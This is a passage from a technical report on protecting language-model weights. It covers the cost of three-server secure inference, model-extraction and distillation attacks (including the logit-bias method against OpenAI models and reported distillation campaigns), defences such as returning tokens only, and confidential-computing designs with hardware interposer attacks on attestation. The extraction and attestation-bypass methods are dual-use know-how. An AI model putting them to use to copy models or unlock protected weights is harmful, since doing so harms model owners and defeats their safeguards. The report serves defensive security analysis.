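Speculative decoding reduces the number of rounds per token for a single user. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. Suppose the draft model proposes four tokens and the pass yields three usable ones on average. The 12,000 rounds in a pass then produce three tokens, so each token takes 4,000 rounds. Traffic per token goes up because the servers also process the rejected guesses.

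This calculation assumes that the client has the draft model's weights and runs the model itself. If the draft model is secret too, the three servers have to run it on shares. A draft model with 12 layers would add 4 × 12 × 150 = 7,200 rounds for the four guesses, bringing the total to 6,400 rounds per usable token. That is still about half the original number, but an owner willing to release a small draft model would need fewer rounds.

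### The bill

Huang and colleagues found that most of the cost of MPC came from charges for data transfer rather than computing. They used Amazon's rate of 2 cents per gigabyte for a dedicated connection. Clouds often charge more for data that leaves over the public internet, and 5 cents is a reasonable assumption for a large customer. The table applies both rates to one million tokens from the 70-billion-parameter model.

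| Traffic included | Total for three servers, per token | At 2 cents per GB | At 5 cents per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight products only | 0.16 GB | $3,200 | $8,100 |
| All steps, scaled up from PUMA | 1.1 GB | $22,000 | $55,000 |
| All steps and preparation, scaled up from semi-honest Mosformer | 26 GB | $520,000 | $1.3 million |

In 2025, companies sold access to open-weight models of this size for around $1 per million tokens. The leading proprietary models mostly cost between $10 and $75 per million output tokens. Even the lowest figure in the table, which leaves out most of the traffic, is more than 40 times the top of that range. Prices change quickly, but a gap this large would remain even after a big change in the price of either models or data.

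Sending data is much cheaper than it appears from these rates. In the pricing Huang and colleagues used, a 50-gigabyte-per-second connection costs $0.0236 per second on top of the volume charge. At full use, that is about 0.05 cents per gigabyte, a fortieth of the volume charge. An owner who could persuade all three hosts to charge only for the connection would pay about $520 per million tokens for the traffic in the second row. A model owner planning a large service should therefore negotiate the network contract before trying to cut traffic by a few percent.

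The owner would still have to rent the GPUs. The three servers together need about 60 GPUs to hold the weights and 128 conversations. Huang and colleagues put a machine with one GPU at about $0.001 per second, so 60 would cost about $0.06 per second. At the speeds estimated above for 128 requests, the rent comes to about $21,000 per million tokens with a delay of 0.5 milliseconds. With a delay of 40 milliseconds, as over long distances, it rises to about $243,000, mostly for time the GPUs spend waiting.

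The time and expense are easier to justify for tasks with long inputs and very short outputs, such as deciding whether a document contains evidence of fraud. The servers process the whole prompt in one pass, so 1,000 tokens take roughly the same 12,000 rounds as a single token. The pass generates at least 1.1 terabytes of traffic, which costs $22 at 2 cents per gigabyte. With a delay of 4 milliseconds and 10-gigabit connections, the answer could arrive in about six minutes plus local computation time. Some companies might accept that for an important decision, but few would for a chat.

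### Changing the model

An owner can also adapt the model to the protocol. Each method reduces only some of the three terms in the formula.

**Low-rank weights** replace one large matrix with the product of two thinner ones. For example, an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67 million weights. Replacing it with an 8,192 by 1,024 matrix and a 1,024 by 8,192 matrix cuts that to 17 million, so the servers need a quarter of the memory and arithmetic. However, they must multiply twice in sequence, which adds a round, and they send 9,216 numbers instead of 8,192.

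*LRD-MPC* (Tang, Wang and Annavaram, 2026) reduces these drawbacks by skipping the truncation after the first multiplication, removing the extra fractional bits after the second, and overlapping communication with computation to hide the added round. This improved performance by up to 33 percent in a semi-honest three-server protocol. The paper's 64-bit numbers had only 5 fractional bits, which left plenty of room to delay truncation. With PUMA's 18 fractional bits, the product of an input and two weights has 54 fractional bits, so any result above 512 would overflow. A language model would need longer numbers or less precision to delay truncation this way.

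**Fine-tuning for MPC** can save more, but the largest savings depend on public weights. In *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference*, Rathee, Li and colleagues (2024) made inference with a 3-billion-parameter model 3.6 to 11.3 times faster. One of their methods, layer freezing, fine-tunes only the upper layers of an open-weight model. The client runs the unchanged lower layers without MPC and sends shares of the result to the servers. Freezing half the layers halves the work done under MPC. Another method, LoRA, adds small secret matrices to the unchanged public weights, so only the small matrices need multiplications between secrets.

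Both methods suit a company that has fine-tuned somebody else's open model, but they don't help one that trained its own model and wants to hide all of it.

Such a company can use the third method of Rathee and colleagues, which merges similar attention heads so that the servers compute fewer softmaxes. Merging heads in groups of four and replacing softmax with a simpler function made prompt processing 3.25 times faster on average, but lowered a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a programming test from 61.0 to 54.9 percent. With three servers, merging alone made token generation only 1.2 times faster. It also does little to reduce delay, because the servers compute all the heads' softmaxes in the same rounds even without merging.

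Removing layers cuts the number of rounds proportionally. But when Rathee and colleagues removed half the layers and fine-tuned the rest, the score on the same test fell to 49.4 percent. A model designed from the start with fewer, wider layers might lose less, and an owner who expects to use MPC could consider this before training.

**Shorter numbers** reduce traffic and computation. Mosformer can switch to 16 or 32 bits for the non-linear steps, where values stay within a known range. In a test on a basic transformer, this cut traffic by 25 percent and running time on a local network by 30 percent, but slightly increased the number of rounds. GPT-2's perplexity rose by 2.4 percent with the switch and 0.3 percent without it.

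These savings are useful but would close only a small part of the gap with ordinary inference. Das and colleagues estimate that private inference at 70 billion parameters costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much.

### Nearby servers or independent ones

Putting all three servers in one building is fastest, because a round of communication takes well under a millisecond, but it makes them much less independent.

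Distance sets a minimum delay that better equipment cannot remove. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and real connections are slower because cables take detours and equipment adds delays. Tang and colleagues measured a delay of almost 35 milliseconds between Southern California and Seattle. At that delay, 12,000 rounds would take about seven minutes per token.

A model owner can look for a compromise between speed and the independence of the hosts. Three companies with data centres in the same metropolitan area might achieve a delay of 1 millisecond, or 12 seconds of waiting per token. They would have different owners, staff and buildings, but would be under the same government. Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Zurich are under three governments and no more than about 620 kilometres apart, so a delay of around 4 milliseconds may be possible, or about 48 seconds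 of waiting per token. If all three hosts had American parent companies, however, the US government could still reach all of them despite the longer wait.

Faster chips will not shorten this delay much. Huang and colleagues expect computing speed to keep improving faster than long-distance networks, so waiting will make up a growing share of the total time. Distant servers mainly need protocols with fewer rounds. At SIGMA's 38 rounds per layer and 40 milliseconds per round, the 70-billion-parameter model would wait about two minutes per token instead of eight minutes. But SIGMA relies on a dealer to achieve this, and Das and colleagues estimate that it would need 1.4 terabytes of keys for a single pass.

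## What users can still learn from the outputs

An owner who hides the weights this way can still lose much of the model's value through its answers. At best, an MPC protocol imitates a perfectly honest machine that holds the weights and returns only outputs, and a customer could copy the model using those outputs alone. Dong and colleagues exclude such copying from PUMA's guarantees and mention differential privacy, which adds random noise to results, as a remedy outside their study. Noise can blur exact scores, but enough noise to stop customers learning from the answers would also make them useless.

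A user who wants to copy the model can try to calculate its weights from the outputs (model extraction) or train another model to imitate the outputs (distillation). Extraction has so far recovered only a small part of any commercial language model, while distillation has become a widespread commercial practice.

### Recovering weights from scores

A language model's final projection matrix turns a hidden vector into token scores, called logits. In LLaMA-7B, it turns 4,096 hidden numbers into 32,000 scores, so the scores can't all vary independently.

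Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden width of two, and its three scores are the first hidden number, the second, and their sum. The hidden vector (2, 1) gives the scores 2, 1 and 3, and (1, 3) gives 1, 3 and 4. A third prompt with the hidden vector (3, 4) gives 3, 4 and 7, which is the sum of the first two sets of scores. Every later set will also be a weighted sum of those two, so a client who sees only scores can work out that the hidden width is two.

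Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this pattern against commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They collected scores for many random prompts and applied singular value decomposition, which shows how many independent directions a set of vectors has. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the count stopped growing at about 2,048, the model's true width.

The same calculation also yields the final matrix, up to an unknown change of coordinates. For example, if the model had only one hidden value, a weight of 6 and a hidden value of 2 would give the same score as a weight of 3 and a hidden value of 4, so a user could not determine which pair the model used from any set of scores.

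Commercial APIs didn't return every token's score. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. A customer could add a large bias to four tokens to push them into the top five, alongside the token that normally ranked first. If the bias was 50 and a token then scored 47 above the normal top token, its original score was 3 below. Each query revealed four scores this way.

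| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The attack was cheap, but it extracted only a small part of the model. In LLaMA-7B, for example, the final matrix has 131 million weights, about 2 percent of the total.

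OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, but the change was incomplete at first. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still describes an OpenAI API that let users add a bias to tokens' scores and see the top token's log-probability, which is enough to find any other token's score by trial and error. By July 2026, according to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), the queries behind the attack no longer worked on the major models.

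Later work has mostly recovered information other than weights. The 2025 inversion paper uses token probabilities to reconstruct hidden prompts. Zhou and colleagues describe LLMmap, a tool that identifies which of 42 model versions an application uses, with over 95 percent accuracy after eight exchanges.

Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains why nobody has extended the attack past the final layer. In a small test network, the inputs varied in only 8 of 64 possible directions. Weights that acted on the other 56 directions never affected an output, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could take other values without changing any answer. This is good evidence that outputs don't determine the original weights. It is less reassuring for an owner, because a copier could use different weights that give the same answers, and because Khilar leaves open whether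 the result holds for realistic models.

Owners who fine-tune a public model are more exposed. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker who already knew the public model recovered the private classification layer built on top of it.

### Distillation campaigns

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service, and the large campaigns have relied on fake accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described much larger campaigns.

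| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during a ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

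These counts come from the accuser, and not every exchange was used to train a new model. Moonshot, for example, passed its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as its own model's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

The US government has made similar accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among the targets.

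A distiller can get a model's outputs without an account. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. Three-server inference does keep the host from collecting transcripts. An ordinary host that can read the traffic could save every prompt and answer as training data, but a host with only shares can't read them.

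### How much ability a copy gains

*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports how much a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, improved after training on worked solutions by GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 0.76 percent to between 51.75 and 54.78 percent. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3.43 percent. On the harder MATH test, Llama scored between 12.09 and 16.33 percent after training on worked solutions, and 11.25 percent after training on answers alone. The GSM8K jump probably exaggerates how much ability Llama acquired from the other models. Llama started below 1 percent and may mainly have learned to write out its steps, and on MATH the worked steps added only about one to five points.

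A distiller can also train the student model further. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, followed distillation with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on problems with checkable answers. The combination worked better than either method alone. It also weakened two defences. Commercial APIs now tend to return a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, but after reinforcement learning, students trained with the help of summaries did about as well as students trained on the full reasoning. A second defence alters the teacher's wording to make it poor training data. Even when the alterations cut the teacher's own performance by 30 percent, the student nearly caught up. The students that went through both stages had at most 3 billion parameters, and all the tests were in mathematics.

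Other defences have done little better. *DistillGuard* (2026) evaluates nine of them on three tests, against a student model that made no attempt to get around them. Of the 27 combinations, only removing the reasoning from maths answers clearly hurt the student, cutting the effectiveness of distillation to 46 percent of its undefended level.

For large models, the evidence is less direct. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion and gives no scores. The US agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development.

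Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, doubts that anyone knows how much distillation contributes to a model's strength. In February, Anthropic reported only 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, against 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models were among China's strongest. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks of July 2026, which weakens the comparison. But that traffic can't explain the strength of models released before it, so it doesn't settle Sokhansanj's question.

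### What a thief of the weights gets

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims in copying a model, accuracy and fidelity. A copy has accuracy if it performs as well as the original on some kind of task, and fidelity if it gives the same outputs on every input. People who train a copy on a model's outputs mostly want accuracy. Someone who steals the weights gets complete fidelity, including on subjects that nobody training a copy thought to ask about.

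Someone who steals the weights doesn't need to train a model or have further access to the owner's service. They can run the stolen model without accounts, bills, usage limits or monitoring, and can fine-tune it to remove its refusals. Someone who distills the model from its outputs has to pay for queries and training, and has to query the service again for each new version.

The difference between learning from a model's outputs and having its weights is greatest when the model has safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable has additional filters on dangerous subjects and Mythos is available only by invitation. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the filters, and turned to models with weaker filters. A thief with the weights would have those skills and could run the model without the filters.

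Distilled copies can be dangerous too, because Claude's safeguards do not carry over to them. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Blocking a topic therefore makes a capability harder to copy, but not impossible.

### When the client takes part in the computation

Many papers on secure inference describe a different arrangement, in which the model owner and the client compute the answer together. The client then holds one share of every intermediate value and can change that share.

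Suppose a hidden value is 3, the next weight is 7, and the client eventually learns their product, 21. If the client cheats by adding 1 to its share of the hidden value, the servers compute with 4 instead of 3, and the result is 28. The difference between the two results is the weight, 7. The client could not control a hidden value this precisely by choosing prompts.

Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues showed in *Muse* (2021) that a client who cheats in semi-honest two-party protocols can learn the weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses outputs alone. Their attack also worked on much deeper networks. The *SEEK* attack mentioned earlier exploits the same weakness.

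Lehmkuhl and colleagues also built a protocol that withstands such clients. After the prompt arrives, it is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than the equivalent semi-honest protocol and sends 1.4 times as much data. In *SIMC*, Chandran, Gupta and colleagues later aimed to provide the same protection with performance close to that of a semi-honest protocol.

In the outsourced arrangement, the client can alter intermediate values only if it also controls one of the three servers, and protocols secure against malicious servers detect such changes. An owner should therefore not assume that "secure two-party inference" offers the same protection with fewer servers. The owner has less reason to trust numerous, anonymous clients than three hosts with contracts and reputations.

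One remaining weakness is that replicated shares require the client to send each share of its prompt to two servers, and a dishonest client could send them different values. The servers would then compute something that no real prompt produces. They can prevent this by comparing short fingerprints of the two copies before they start.

### Returning tokens instead of scores

The simplest protection against the extraction attack is to return only the chosen token. The attack needs scores for more tokens than the model's hidden width, which is 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter model in the cost estimates. A client could estimate a likely token's probability by sending the same prompt a thousand times and counting how often the token appears, but almost all of the tokens needed for the attack would never appear.

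The owner should also refuse to let customers add a bias to the scores. Carlini and colleagues could recover a score with about four queries even when the API returned no probabilities, as long as it accepted a bias. They suggest letting customers list forbidden tokens instead, which serves some of the same purposes without enabling their attack. Letting customers freely set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, could also leak scores.

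Choosing the token on shares adds little time to running the model. The knockout comparison of 32,000 scores has 15 levels, each of which takes 18 rounds for Mosformer's comparison and one more to carry the winner forward. The total is 285 rounds, which adds about 2 percent to the 12,000 estimated for the 70-billion-parameter model. With a delay of 4 milliseconds per round, this adds 1.1 seconds to the model's 48.

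Most services pick tokens partly at random. The servers can do this by adding a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total, which selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. The random numbers don't depend on the prompt, so the owner can prepare shares of them in advance. Each server needs about half a megabyte of shares per generated token. Sampling rules that first discard unlikely tokens need more comparisons.

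A gateway run by the model owner can choose the token instead, which takes one exchange with the gateway rather than 285 rounds between the servers. The servers send the gateway their shares of the scores, less than a megabyte in all. The gateway rebuilds the scores, picks a token in the ordinary way and returns shares of that token. The owner already knows the weights, so it learns nothing new from the scores. An intruder in the gateway could collect scores and use them to recover the final matrix, but not the layers below it.

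If customers need probabilities, the servers can add noise to them with almost no overhead, because adding shared numbers takes no messages. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* proposes perturbing the scores to hide the width. In Khilar's tests, however, plain random noise left the width visible at every level tested, although stronger noise degraded the recovered matrix proportionally more. In three-server inference, the hosts know the width anyway.

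None of this does much to prevent distillation, which uses the model's output text, but an owner can still choose how much text to release. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) lists reasoning traces and token probabilities among the outputs that help competitors most, and shows that a defence can look better or worse depending on whether customers may write the start of the model's reply. Short answers reveal the least. A service that only reports whether a document contains evidence of fraud gives a distiller one bit per query, and three-server inference also adds the least overhead for this kind of task.

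### Who can watch for abuse

Even if neither the owner nor the hosts can read prompts and answers, the number, timing and length of each account's requests remain visible. This is enough to enforce rate limits and check for several warning signs that the US agencies recommend monitoring, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with far more traffic than their price would suggest.

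Other signs are in the text. Alibaba's campaign, for instance, added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Anyone who could read the prompts could search for that instruction, but the servers cannot read them.

A gateway that reads the text lets the owner check customers' identities, run classifiers on prompts and answers, compare accounts, and keep records for later investigations. The owner can also follow the agencies' advice to alter responses subtly when it suspects distillation. The gateway must not run on any of the three hosts' machines, because that host could then save every exchange and use them to distill the model for free.

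An owner who has promised clients privacy can instead run a classifier on shares and have the servers reveal only its verdict. If the classifier has 12 layers and takes 150 rounds per layer, checking the prompt and the finished answer takes 3,600 rounds. The large model takes 6 million rounds to produce a 500-token answer, so the check adds less than 0.1%. However, no employee can read a blocked prompt to see whether the classifier made a mistake, and a classifier that judges one exchange at a time will miss a campaign spread over thousands of accounts.

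That second weakness is serious. Javaheri and colleagues point out that a single request for a proof may come from a researcher or a distiller, and that only a group of related requests is likely to show the difference. They think current methods of this kind probably detect distillation campaigns only after the fact, even at companies that can read all the text. An owner who cannot read the text would have to rely almost entirely on account records.

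### If distillation is easy, why hide the weights?

Carlini and colleagues end by asking whether attacks on weights threaten developers any more than distillation through ordinary access already does. The same question applies to defences. A model is valuable for what it can do, and if a competitor can copy much of that with a few thousand accounts, an owner who pays hundreds or thousands of times the normal price of inference to hide the weights has still left much of the model's value unprotected. The problem looks worse because Javaheri and colleagues expect no defence applied to single answers to stop distillation. A competitor can train a model on any explanation that is clear enough to help a customer.

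One reply is that the owner can respond to distillation by banning accounts, demanding identification, withholding the model's reasoning or limiting sales. A distiller who loses access stops getting new material, but nobody can take back stolen weights. A second reply concerns models that are not on general sale. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which the public cannot access, but a host that could read such a model's weights could take it without an account.

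Sokhansanj argues that distillation is hard to treat as trade secret theft in the United States because any customer can obtain a model's ordinary outputs, while the owner keeps the model itself secret. Trade secret protection requires reasonable efforts at secrecy, so an owner who guards the weights also preserves a legal claim over them that it probably doesn't have over the outputs.

These replies are convincing for a restricted model, or one whose filters block its dangerous abilities. They are much less convincing for a model that anyone can pay to use and that explains its answers at length. The owner of such a model would probably get more protection for its money from better account checks than from secret sharing.

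Three-server inference unintentionally hinders distillation because it is slow. Its estimated speed is 2.9 tokens per second for a batch of 128 requests on a near network. At that rate, assuming 1,000 tokens per answer, Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges would take more than four years and Alibaba's 151 million would take about 1,650 years. Faster protocols will weaken this protection, and it disappears if the owner also sells the model through an ordinary API.

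## Confidential computing as the main alternative

Confidential computing slows a language model by a few percent, while three-server inference slows it by a factor of hundreds or more. Anyone proposing three-server inference therefore has to explain why a trusted execution environment (TEE) on a single host is not enough. The weights are whole and readable inside a TEE, and only the chip keeps the host's staff and software from accessing them.

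### How the weights reach the chip

Newer TEEs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect an entire virtual machine and encrypt its memory with keys that the host's software never has. Intel's older SGX protects a single program. NVIDIA has added a confidential mode that extends protection from the processor to the GPU.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a reference design in which the encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage, because only a key service can unlock them. Loading the model takes five steps:

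1. The owner encrypts the weights on its own machine, uploads the result to the host's storage and gives the key to the key service.
2. The host starts a protected virtual machine from a software image that the owner has approved. The hardware computes a measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the image.
3. The virtual machine generates a temporary public key and a matching private key. It then obtains a signed report containing the measurement and the public key. This report is the attestation. The GPU supplies a similar report on its own configuration.
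4. The key service checks that a genuine chip signed the report and that the measurement is on the owner's approved list. If so, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The virtual machine uses its private key to recover the weights' key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

The host relays all these messages but sees only encrypted weights, a report and an encrypted key. If the host modifies the program to write the weights to disk, the measurement changes and the key service does not send the key.

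A measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the owner approves a program with a flaw that leaks weights, that program will still pass attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a small, generic loader that contains no secrets, so that every party can inspect its source code. The parties can also compile the code separately and check that their results match, which guards against a tampered compiler or build machine.

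The architecture can arrive encrypted along with the weights, which is a real advantage over three-server inference.

### Who controls the key

The security of the weights depends as much on the key service as on the chip. The easiest key service to use is the host's own, which often has built-in support for attestation. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that someone who takes over the owner's administrator account at Amazon, for example, could find the encrypted weights, edit one access rule and decrypt them without compromising the TEE. The host could also bypass the rules, since the key service runs on its machines.

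An owner who distrusts the host should run the key service on its own machines. The owner then has to write software that checks attestations correctly, which is difficult, and a mistake could make the software accept a fake attestation. Keeping the key inside the TEE, as RAND requires at SL4, is awkward because some protected virtual machines have no permanent storage for it.

A server needs the key only when it loads the model, so the owner can disconnect the key service the rest of the time. The owner also has to remove old software versions from the approved list. Otherwise a thief can run a retired version that still passes attestation and extract the weights through a known flaw. The key service should also withhold the key from any virtual machine running in debug mode, which lets the host inspect the machine's memory.

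The owner can use secret sharing to split the key into three shares and give each to a different key service, so that no single service can unlock the model. This adds negligible delay because a key is only a few dozen bytes long and the TEE rebuilds it once each time it starts. However, the TEE still holds the whole key and all the weights afterward.

### Measured overheads

In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues ran Llama2 models on Intel processors and on a rented NVIDIA H100 GPU, with and without confidential computing protection.

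| Model and hardware | Protection | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2, one Intel server processor | SGX | 4.8 to 6.2% |
| Llama2, one Intel server processor | TDX | 5.5 to 10.7% |
| Llama2, two Intel processors in one server | TDX | 12 to 24% |
| Llama2, two Intel processors in one server | SGX | Up to 230% |
| Llama2 7B, one H100 GPU | NVIDIA confidential mode | 4.4 to 7.5% |

Most of the GPU overhead comes from encrypting data sent from the CPU and from a short extra delay each time the CPU starts a GPU task. Larger batches and longer prompts give the GPU more work per transfer, so the overhead shrinks.

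Two processors do worse than one because they have to encrypt everything they send each other, and because the drivers for TDX and SGX place data in the wrong processor's memory. The 70-billion-parameter Llama2 had to run on two because it did not fit in one processor's memory, and it needed more than 200 milliseconds per token, which is slower than most people read. A memory setting that normally speeds up AI work raised the overhead from about 5 to 42 percent.

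Large models also need several GPUs, and confidential H100s communicate slowly with each other. Chrapek and colleagues note that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, so confidential GPUs have to communicate through the main processor. Between separate rented machines, this limits traffic to 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without protection.

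For example, a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 might be divided between two such machines. In a common arrangement, the GPUs exchange one vector of 16-bit numbers twice per layer for each token, or 2.6 megabytes per token. A 1,000-token prompt generates 2.6 gigabytes of traffic in each direction, which takes 0.9 seconds at the protected speed and 0.07 seconds at the normal one. Generating a new token takes only about a millisecond longer at the protected speed, plus the delay of each exchange. Users would notice the difference mainly with long prompts.

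NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt the direct connection between GPUs, so they can exchange data directly again. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines TDX with several Blackwell GPUs and protects the weights in the processor, in GPU memory and on every link between them. Chrapek and colleagues expected the extra encryption to add noticeable overhead, because memory encryption accounted for much of the overhead on processors. An owner should therefore test its model on the full number of GPUs rather than rely on single-GPU results.

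### Products for users and products for model owners

The same hardware can protect a user's prompts from the model company or a company's weights from the host, depending on who checks the attestation. The user's software checks it before sending a prompt, or the weight owner's key service checks it before releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

Most products so far are designed to protect users' data. In September 2026 Cohere added an encrypted tier to Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated copy of Cohere's models. Kerner reports that the tier runs on TDX or SEV-SNP with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, at no extra charge (*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, 2026). Cohere promises that neither it nor the cloud provider can read customers' data. It supplies an attestation report with every answer and plans to publish the serving software for auditors. Kerner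 found it unclear whether the hardware check happens on every request or only when the machine starts.

Such a product may also hide the weights from the host, but it can keep customers' prompts private without doing so. For example, the host may be able to read the weights on disk before they enter the TEE. A model owner should therefore ask any vendor which party holds the key to the weights and what that party checks before releasing the key.

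In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for companies that want to install their models on customers' machines. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says it "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The mechanism would protect the model equally well from a cloud company.

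The manifest is a signed file that names a set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence required to unlock them. A key broker sends each machine a random, single-use challenge, which the machine has to include in its attestation, so an old attestation won't work. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique explains that permission also expires, and the machine has to renew it at set intervals or stop serving the model and erase its key. A custodian runs the broker, so an owner worried about its host should choose a different party as custodian.

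The public demonstration proves little about security. It runs the broker and the model server as one ordinary Python program, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. All 91 conformance tests pass, but they use artificial certificates and do not check GPU signatures. OPAQUE says it separately ran the key exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. This is better evidence, but it comes from the developer and shows only that the exchange works, not that it withstands an attack.

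One known attack relays a genuine attestation report from a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, in which a client verified a legitimate server but sent its encrypted data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp. The manifest's broker encrypts the key for the machine named in the report, so a machine that relays another's report should not be able to read the key. An owner should ask to see this defence tested on real hardware.

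### Attacks through the memory modules

A TEE encrypts data before it leaves the processor for the memory modules. In 2025 several research groups showed that an interposer, a cheap circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot, can defeat this protection. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the first two, Battering RAM and WireTap, at $50 to $1,000.

Both attacks exploited a shortcut in the encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current TEEs encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result every time. Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can use one to access data stored through the other. WireTap only observes the encrypted data. An attacker who knows what one encrypted value stands for can recognise it whenever it reappears, and gradually build a dictionary of known values.

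A dictionary is impractical for reading weights directly, because the encryption works on 16-byte blocks, each holding eight 16-bit weights, and there are far too many combinations to list. But it works well for recovering cryptographic keys. A program signing a message reads repeatedly from a small table, and the secret key determines which entry it reads each time, so someone who recognises the entries can work out the key.

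*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) used this method on DDR5, the memory type in current servers. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment would cost about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker must also control the operating system kernel to place the targeted data on the one memory module being observed. According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the attack takes three minutes.

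Researchers extracted an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine by watching it sign a single report. With that key, they could forge a report that any software was running inside a TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation with a report from another computer while running the workload unprotected. A key service that received such a report would send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights.

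In September 2026, *DDRop*, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, described an interposer with $159 worth of parts that makes the memory ignore selected writes. The processor then reads old data as if it were current, and the encryption does not detect this because the old data still decrypts correctly. An attacker can block the writes that should clear a new table of memory addresses, leaving their own entries in it and gaining access to any part of memory. On TDX, the researchers switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored the original settings. Each attempt to switch the mode had a 50 percent chance of success.

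*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attack could read a victim's memory only in TDX's default mode. A stricter mode blocks this, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could still make their own virtual machine pass attestation as approved software.

The manufacturers do not plan to fix the 2025 attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and repeats that the products do not promise to stop physical attacks of this kind. SC Media reports that AMD took the same position. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's statement that a microcode update (a change to a processor's internal instructions) cannot repair the encryption in existing chips. Intel's older chips for personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory,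 whereas its server chips protect up to a terabyte.

### Attacks that need no visit

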